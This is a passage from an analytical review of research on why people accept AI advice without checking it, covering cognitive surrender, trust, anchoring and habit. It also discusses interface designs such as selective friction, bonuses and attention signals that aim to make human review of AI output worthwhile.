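Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, asked people directly how motivated they felt. According to an article on their work in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, more than 3,500 people in four studies did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting emails or brainstorming, with or without AI. The AI improved their work, but people who moved on to a task without it felt less motivated and more bored. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports that motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% on average.

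Boredom may have causes other than a growing dislike of effort. Writing an email alone may seem dull after watching a chatbot produce one in seconds. People may also enjoy their work less when they have little part in it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in early creative work can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the result.

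AI can also raise motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes several studies in which it did. In one, English learners who had help from ChatGPT wrote more accurately and felt more motivated than a comparison group. These studies covered how people feel about learning with AI, whereas Liu's and Suqing Wu's experiments covered later work without AI, so both findings could be right.

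None of these experiments measured whether people check AI advice. Checking often involves doing part of a task oneself, so someone who has become less willing or less able to work alone might also check less. An experimenter could test this by giving people answers or hints from an AI for a while, then showing them advice with the evidence one click away and recording who opens it.

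## Other explanations for accepting AI advice unexamined

Under the expected value of control, someone who accepts AI advice without checking it has weighed the effort of a check against its likely benefit, however roughly. But she may have accepted the advice without weighing anything, because she trusts the AI, finds its answer hard to set aside once she has seen it, or is in the habit of accepting answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose another possibility, "cognitive surrender", in which people stop reasoning and adopt the AI's judgment as their own.

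### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They distinguish surrender from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge, as when using a calculator. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that in surrender, the person adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

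*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports this distinction, arguing that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people faster at mathematics without the loss of knowledge it finds with generative AI. However, it reports that the pattern depended on supervision. If people surrender less when supervised, they are still responding to consequences.

Shaw and Nave tested the idea with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers to reasoning puzzles. Each person had seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. They could use or ignore a chatbot shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

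The first study tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer (Shaw and Nave's summary gives 15). People with a chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77% compared with 65%), and getting more wrong answers from it did not clearly lower their confidence.

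The 79.8% follow rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have thought of the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy, 14.3 points across all puzzles, gives a better estimate. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it affected only those answers, it lowered accuracy on them by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 wrong answers people asked for, they followed about 80 but lost only about 27 correct solutions. They would probably have got most of the others wrong without help.

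Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave counted all of these cases as surrender, including any cases in which the person worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

### The time limit and the bonus

In the second study, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. In the third, 238 of 450 people earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Everyone in both studies could use the chatbot for all but one puzzle. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The last two columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice.

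| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

The time limit lowered accuracy in every column, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as before (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Under the cost-benefit model, we would expect more acceptance under time pressure. But this is a weak test because the limit also left less time to use the chatbot, and Shaw and Nave counted late answers as wrong.

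The bonus and feedback had a clearer effect. People who received them rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

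Because the study changed the money and the feedback together, it can't show which one helped. Suppose a person would solve 46% of the puzzles on her own and believes the chatbot is right 90% of the time. If we ignore the lottery and the risk of rejecting a right answer, thinking a puzzle through is worth 20 cents × 0.10 × 0.46, or about 0.9 cents. If she learns from feedback that the chatbot is wrong half the time, thinking it through is worth 4.6 cents, although her pay hasn't changed. People may also have learned from the feedback that the puzzles contain tricks, which would help explain why the largest improvement, 22 points, came on the puzzle without a chatbot.

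Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback in experiments on film questions, and correct answers rose by only five to seven points among people with AI advice. Their data on how often people declined to answer are more useful for judging cognitive surrender. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, people without AI declined 41% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 8%. People lost 10 cents for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. Based on the shares of right and wrong answers, average losses were about 6 cents per question with AI access and half a cent without it.

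This may have been a sensible response to a false belief, even though it looks like surrender. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI access and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average. Someone who really had a 73.5% chance of being right should answer, because she would gain 4.7 cents on average.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they did not find this in any of the three experiments that tested it. When the reminders appeared, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 6 points with AI and 9 points without it, a difference that could easily be chance. So people with AI advice still responded to stakes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had handed over the decision entirely.

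### Trust in the AI

Trust in AI predicts acceptance of its advice well. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their scores.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by surveying attitudes a week before the task. In the task, 2,784 people reviewed ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Among the 1,230 who had completed the survey, those with more favorable attitudes to AI missed more errors, while skeptics caught more but raised more false alarms. Attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the study measured. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

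This is the best evidence for trust as a rival explanation, but the cost-benefit model already includes one form of trust, the belief that the AI is almost always right. Trust is a separate explanation only if it changes behavior in another way, for example if someone who likes AI accepts its advice even when she knows it is often wrong. Beck and colleagues' survey measured general attitudes, so it can't distinguish liking AI from believing it is accurate. In the survey of people who use AI at work, general trust made no difference after accounting for confidence in the AI on the particular task.

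Trust also can't explain all the changes in acceptance. Beck and colleagues had half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's, and this half rejected fewer figures. Rejecting a figure took them more work, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they trusted the AI more. When Johnson raised the stakes, people accepted more wrong advice, although both groups had the same median trust score. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

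### Anchoring on the AI's answer

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can pull people's later estimates towards it, an effect they called anchoring. An AI's answer could work the same way, so that a physician who has read "pneumonia" interprets the rest of the chart with that diagnosis in mind. If so, putting more effort into checking the answer might not help much, because the answer would influence the check.

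Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for anchoring among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues modeled the second estimate as a weighted average:

Final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × AI estimate

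A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. In the statistical model, the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and it counted more when time was short. In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, the expert moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was.

Rosbach and colleagues note that giving good, independent advice a weight of about 50% is generally rational, and the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, so a large weight is not necessarily a mistake. The study also had no group that made both estimates without AI. Experts' estimates vary between occasions, and a second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's whenever both were close to the truth. Some of the apparent anchoring, and some of the 7%, could therefore have occurred even if the experts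 had ignored the AI.

Errors that persist after real checking would be better evidence for anchoring. In the chest X-ray experiment, a logged check preceded about a quarter of the decisions to follow a wrong recommendation. Johnson found that people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI disagreed in the low-stakes group but not in the high-stakes group. However, people can also misread an X-ray or doubt themselves without being influenced by the AI. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to show the same evidence to people who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

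### Habit

A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the response is still useful. Someone who has accepted thousands of harmless answers might click "accept" before considering the next one. Shaw and Nave allow for this with a route they call "autopilot", in which a person passes on the AI's answer without thinking for herself. They also found that people differed consistently in how they used the chatbot. In the second study, 315 people consulted it at least twice, and 170 consulted it once or never. In the third, the bonus and feedback helped both groups but did not clearly change how much the frequent users depended on the chatbot's accuracy.

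Those differences could also come from trust, which was higher among the frequent users. Acceptance that stays the same when the payoff changes would be a clearer sign of habit. Beck and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since its bonus was ineffective. In Shaw and Nave's third study, however, people rejected twice as many wrong answers within a session of seven puzzles.

A weaker version of the habit account is compatible with the expected value of control. The theory needs a default response, and habit is a plausible source of it. People would then weigh costs and benefits only when deciding whether to override the habit.

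### Could any result refute the cost-benefit model?

In Shaw and Nave's third study, people followed an AI's wrong answers even when they were paid for correct ones. Cost-benefit reasoning could still explain this. In the rule that Holstein and colleagues use, higher stakes weaken the incentive to accept an AI's advice to save effort but never remove it, so the model predicts some acceptance at any finite stakes.

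The model's weakness is that it can also fit nearly any other result. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people knew that an AI was right 85% of the time. When they had reason to care about how others saw them, they followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, replacing its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. They took no longer to decide, so a change in effort probably doesn't explain the result. A defender of the model can still explain it by adding the value of looking independent.

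| Result | Explanation within the model |
|---|---|
| A bonus with feedback reduced acceptance of wrong answers (Shaw and Nave) | Being right paid more, and people learned that the AI was often wrong |
| A bonus made no difference (Beck and colleagues) | It was too small, or people could not find the errors |
| Higher stakes increased acceptance of wrong advice (Johnson) | People doubted their own ability |
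| People rejected advice from an AI they knew was better (*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*) | They cared how they looked |

Each explanation is plausible. Beck and colleagues paid a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, so an average participant could expect about 7.5 pence for ten figures. Some errors were also hard to spot. Participants correctly handled 82% of the figures with simple typing errors, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. However, all four explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the model explains little if it can be made to fit any result.

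Effort can make people either more or less likely to accept advice. The cost-benefit model predicts more acceptance when advice is harder to check, but *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people took less advice when it was more work to process. Both could be true, since understanding a recommendation and verifying it are different kinds of work. Unless researchers specify in advance which kind an experiment changes, either result will seem to confirm the model.

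The model makes some testable predictions. Because the benefit of a check depends on the stakes multiplied by the chance that the AI is wrong, doubling the stakes should increase checking exactly as much as doubling the expected error rate. This holds whatever the shape of the effort cost, provided that false alarms are rare and the stakes include everything the person cares about. Higher stakes should also make no difference to how much people check when checking can't affect the outcome. If people checked more anyway, a defender of the model could not explain this by a high effort cost or a small bonus.

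### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published experiment appears to vary the stakes and the efficacy of checking AI advice separately and test whether each changes the effect of the other. Beck and colleagues came close. They combined a bonus with extra work for rejecting a figure and with different early error rates, but they did not vary how much a check could achieve. The maze studies combined a bonus with an explanation that changed effort and efficacy at the same time.

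Most experiments also don't examine whether people check the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being skeptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. All 18 studies it classifies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. None examined all three, so researchers have mostly had to infer what happened between seeing the advice and following it.

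A better experiment could give people a live chatbot that they are free to ignore. Shaw recommends this in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), because reacting to a ready-made AI answer is different from deciding whether and how to ask for one. To hold trust constant, the experimenter would tell everyone that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, demonstrate this accuracy in practice rounds, and repeatedly ask participants how likely its answers are to be right.

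Some people could earn 2 cents per answer and others $1. Half of each group would earn the money by answering correctly. A computer would pay the other half at random but equally often, as in Frömer and colleagues' Stroop experiments. Checking an answer would then take the same work and reveal the same errors for everyone, but it would affect pay only for those paid for correct answers. Software would record whether people opened the source and how long they spent on it, and people would rate their effort.

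Two more groups would test for anchoring. Both would have to read the source before answering, but only one would see the chatbot's answer. If that group made the chatbot's particular mistakes more often, the chatbot's answer must have influenced how people used the evidence. Finally, the experimenter would ask everyone who had a chatbot which answers they had worked out themselves. Shaw and Nave did not report such a measure, although their idea centers on people not noticing the transfer.

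| Explanation | Effect of higher stakes | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits | More checking, but only when being right affects pay | Doubling the expected error rate has the same effect as doubling the stakes |
| Trust | Little, if trust stays the same | People who like AI check less even when they expect as many errors as others do |
| Anchoring | Perhaps more checking, but many of the same errors | People repeat the AI's mistakes after reading the evidence |
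| Habit | Little at first | People keep accepting after the payoff changes |
| Cognitive surrender | Little, once people have consulted the AI | People mistake the AI's answers for their own |

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose higher stakes raised the share of people who check from 30% to 50% when being right affects pay, and left it at 30% when pay is random. With one decision per person, the experimenter would need about 175 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If higher stakes raised checking to only 40%, each group would need nearly 700.

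## Interfaces that demand effort only where review pays

Designers can make it harder for people to accept AI advice unchecked, whatever their reasons for doing so, for example by hiding the advice for half a minute or asking for the user's own answer first. These obstacles take effort every time they appear, and the cost-benefit model implies that in many cases this effort is wasted. A policy of selective friction uses them only when human review is likely to help.

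### Choosing the cases

A person who reviews a case may correct a wrong answer from the AI, but she may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Asking her for a review is worthwhile when:

stakes × [P(AI wrong) × P(she corrects it) − P(AI right) × P(she spoils it)] > effort cost of the review

The part in square brackets is how much her review raises the chance of a right decision. The table uses invented numbers, with stakes of 100 points and a review that takes 4 points of effort.

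| Case | AI is wrong | She corrects a wrong answer | She spoils a right answer | Gain from review | Ask her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scan is blurred, but she can examine the patient | 40% | 50% | 5% | 17 points | Yes |
| The disease is one she has never seen | 40% | 5% | 5% | −1 point | No |
| The record omits a drug the patient has mentioned to her | 10% | 60% | 1% | 5.1 points | Yes |
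| The case is routine | 2% | 60% | 1% | 0.2 points | No |

An interface that prompted her for a review whenever the AI's confidence was below 80% would get two of these cases wrong. It would prompt her about the unfamiliar disease, where she can't help, but not about the missing drug, where she can.

People often can't fix an AI's mistakes even when they suspect them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw an AI's two candidate answers to each question. When the AI was wrong and they rejected its suggestion, their answer was correct only 28.9% of the time.

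An AI's low confidence is a useful trigger for human review if people do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study at Google DeepMind. An AI fact-checker and a pool of online workers separately judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the workers' majority vote was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

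Those figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the workers about 82%, so letting people overrule it there would have lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which probably overstates the gain a little.

### Friction on every case

Early designs demanded extra effort from users on every case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a physician's quick judgment. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

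Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs required people to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with it. Correct choices on these questions rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right.

Across all questions, however, people were right about the ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. The extra thought seems to have caused nearly as many errors as it prevented.

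Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a 5-point scale) and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide to which design prevents errors.

Cognitive forcing helped people high in need for cognition more than people low in it. When the AI was wrong, the share of the high group who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The two groups improved about equally when only the choice of ingredient was counted.

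Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The type of prompt can also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing projects. They missed the fewest errors when the interface made them question the plan's assumptions, and the most when it showed them "what if" questions.

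Friction can cancel the time an AI saves. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that made them work harder. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another replied only with questions, and a third showed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six raised workload compared with the ordinary chatbot and, on average, took longer than writing without AI. But participants felt the text was more their own, and with most of the designs they remembered more of it. A teacher might accept that trade-off, but someone who only needs the paragraph would do better to write it without AI.

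### Bonuses for independent answers

An employer can also reward effort instead of forcing it. To offset the effort of solving a case alone, Holstein and colleagues add to their acceptance rule a bonus, θ, for each correct answer a person reaches on her own. She should then accept the advice when:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The last term disappears when θ = λ / P_H. The radiologist in the earlier example is right 90% of the time and needs 2 points of effort per scan, so a bonus of 2.2 points would lead her to accept only advice at least as accurate as her own reading.

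In the experiment with 180 people and distorted images, one group earned 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a uniform bonus of 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third group earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
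|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where the AI outperforms people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

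Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, but only the targeted one came with higher overall accuracy, and the gain was one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report this gain as highly significant, which is doubtful. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations with 60 people in each group would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. They gave more weight to participants with more consistent results, and the test seems to have treated those weights as extra data. The gain of 7.4 points on images where people outperform the AI is 0.25 standard deviations, which could also be chance in groups of this size, but the fall in acceptance is too large to be chance.

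People with the targeted bonus also accepted less advice where the AI was better than they were. This underreliance did not appear to hurt their accuracy on those images, which was higher than without a bonus. One reason may be that many people who chose to solve an image then entered the AI's answer. Some of them did agree with it, as the 17.3% rate without any bonus suggests, but participants admitted choosing "solve" just to collect the money.

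The targeted bonus also increased people's reported mental load, and they finished fewer images. The bonus depended only on the AI's confidence, not on whether a person could do better. Accuracy on images with the bonus was 53.7%, compared with 52.4% on the same images for the group without bonuses. By the rule above, a bonus is wasted on images that are hard for everyone.

### Showing people where to look

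An interface can point to a problem without offering a solution. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with direct advice in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), using about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it only marked such moments as important (an attention signal). Players also played some games without help.

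Both signals improved play compared with no help. Action signals helped more at the critical moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the next moves, which they played without help. Attention signals helped less at first but led to stronger play afterwards.

According to the expected value of control theory, an attention signal, which tells a player that there is a good move to find, raises the expected benefit of thinking. An action signal, which tells her the move, removes most of the reason to think. A player who works out the move herself also understands the position she ends up in, but she has to be able to find it. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, and novices got less.

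In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues propose choosing interventions in a chess game based on how the person is likely to play afterwards. A move that is best for a chess engine may need a precise follow-up that a human player will miss, so recommending it can leave the player worse off.

Chess is a favourable setting for attention signals because an engine can identify critical moments very reliably. A hospital system that often flagged routine moments as critical would produce the kind of alert that physicians already override.

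### When to withhold advice

Advice can improve an expert's decision only if it contradicts her, and she must then spend time working out who is right. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore propose an AI that withholds its advice when the expected improvement is worth less than that time. The improvement depends on how often this expert is wrong and how likely she is to accept the advice. If she nearly always rejects advice on a certain kind of case, even accurate advice mostly wastes her time. In simulations based partly on real data, their selective adviser added more value than the alternatives.

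Unnecessary advice may also make people ignore later advice that they need. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this with a user's engagement, the probability that she follows the next piece of advice:

After advice she did not need: new engagement = engagement × (1 − η)

After useful advice or a mistake of her own: new engagement = engagement + η × (1 − engagement)

In their main simulation, η is 0.3, so three unnecessary pieces of advice lower a fully engaged user's engagement to 0.34. If she then faces an unfamiliar problem that she would solve alone only 30% of the time, she has a 54% chance of getting it right. Without the unnecessary advice, she would have been certain to succeed, because the AI's advice is always correct in the model.

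Over 100 decisions, a simulated person was right 91% of the time when the AI planned its advice to preserve her engagement, 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. When planning, the AI mostly withheld advice in familiar situations, where she was always right anyway. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered that accuracy to 80%, the best policy was to advise every time. They have no data from people yet. If the AI makes mistakes, engaging less with its advice would sometimes protect the user.

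A designer might instead withhold advice when the AI is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with "selective friction", which means showing the prediction beside a yellow warning flag. The paper's main concern is discrimination under UK law. A credit model may be less certain about applicants from groups with little lending history, so withholding its uncertain predictions would send more of those applicants to unaided loan officers, with longer waits and less consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues consider the flag legally safer because the officer still sees the prediction, although the same groups would also get more flags.

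They did not test either design on users, and they are unsure whether flags would improve decisions. A loan officer is no better than the model at predicting whether an applicant will lose his job next year. If she has no other relevant information, reviewing a flagged application takes effort but cannot improve her decision.

### Triggers based on the user

The chance that a review helps also depends on what the person would have done without it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested friction that appears only when a user's trust in the AI is high. Participants answered 30 questions in a row. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned which answers were right, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors worked on written cases.

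Before the researchers added any pauses or explanations, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced overreliance. Showing reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

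This is some of the most direct evidence for selective friction, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. Participants also had to report their trust after every question, which few people would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's earlier use of the AI, but none of their methods was accurate enough.

Overreliance might be easier to detect than trust. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links overreliance to patterns of mouse and keyboard use. People who relied less on wrong answers tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the AI's response, while those who relied more kept returning to the response. The study did not use these patterns to trigger friction, and people might also return to a response to check it.

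None of these triggers includes an estimate of whether the person could correct the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues' adviser does estimate how good each expert is at different kinds of decision, but they tested it only in simulations. A hospital could start by using its own records to compare how often physicians' changes to the AI's diagnoses were right for each type of case.

### How selective friction can fail

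A trigger based on low confidence misses errors that the AI makes with high confidence. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cutoff, so more than half would have reached the user without any friction. If users learn to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that an answer is safe, these errors could even become more convincing.

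Raising the confidence cutoff below which the interface prompts a review catches more of these errors but takes more work. With a cutoff of 75% instead of 62%, the workers would have reviewed 611 sentences instead of 280, and the combined accuracy would no longer have been higher than the AI's alone. A less demanding safeguard is to ask for a review of a few randomly chosen confident answers. About 8% of the AI's confident verdicts were wrong, so 40 random reviews would contain about three errors, enough for an employer to see that confident answers can be wrong.

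Frequent prompts can also become routine, like hospital alerts and coding agents' requests for permission.

People also find ways around friction. One of Chen and Gero's participants met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to prompts, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. Neither put the extra effort into thinking about the text. Holstein and colleagues' participants who copied the AI's answer to earn the bonus did much the same. People can get around a required explanation or a minimum waiting time in similar ways, because software can measure typing and waiting more easily than thinking.

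Others may stop using the system. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users typically abandon demanding systems in consumer applications and routine decisions, even when the demands improve their decisions. He thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept them. This is expert opinion, and the experiments above can't test it because their participants had agreed to use whatever design they received.

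A milder design can prevent more errors than a strict one if fewer users switch it off. Suppose people make wrong decisions in 10% of cases without prompts, 6% with strict prompts and 7% with mild ones. If 40% of users switch off the strict prompts and 5% switch off the mild ones, the overall error rate is 7.6% for the strict design and 7.2% for the mild one.

### Friction compared with easier checks

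Making a check easier can reduce errors as much as requiring it, without giving people a reason to avoid it. In the worked example on how much to check, someone with a 98% accurate AI did best by not checking at all. The table compares a rule that forces her to check at an intensity of 0.69 with a tool that halves the effort of checking.

| | No change | Forced check | Easier check |
|---|---|---|---|
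| Effort cost per unit of checking | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intensity of checking | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wrong decisions | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Value to her after effort | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.3 |

She chooses that intensity herself with the tool and ends up 0.3 points better off, whereas the rule leaves her 0.4 points worse off, so she would turn it off if she could. If other people lose 900 points when she is wrong, either the tool or the rule is worth 9 points to them. Friction is therefore easiest to justify where others bear most of the harm and nobody knows how to make the check easier.

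For the sentences where the AI was least sure, Jain and colleagues made checking easier by showing some workers only the AI's search results and quotations from the sources it had found. When the AI's own verdict was right, these workers were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for workers without help, so the evidence did not mislead them. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than workers without help when the AI was wrong. With a larger group of workers who saw only the evidence, the combined system judged 91.3% of all the sentences correctly.

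By a later round, the workers had become better at fact-checking, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working without help. A designer would have to keep measuring whether a tool helps, because people's unaided accuracy changes with practice.

Evidence that is easy to reach may also go unused. In the experiment with difficult yes-or-no questions, most participants never opened a link. A small amount of friction could help if it took people straight to the evidence. For example, when a physician is likely to have information the AI lacks, the interface could open the patient's medication list and prompt her to check whether it is up to date before showing the AI's diagnosis. This would take her a few seconds and focus her effort on the part of the check that only she can do.
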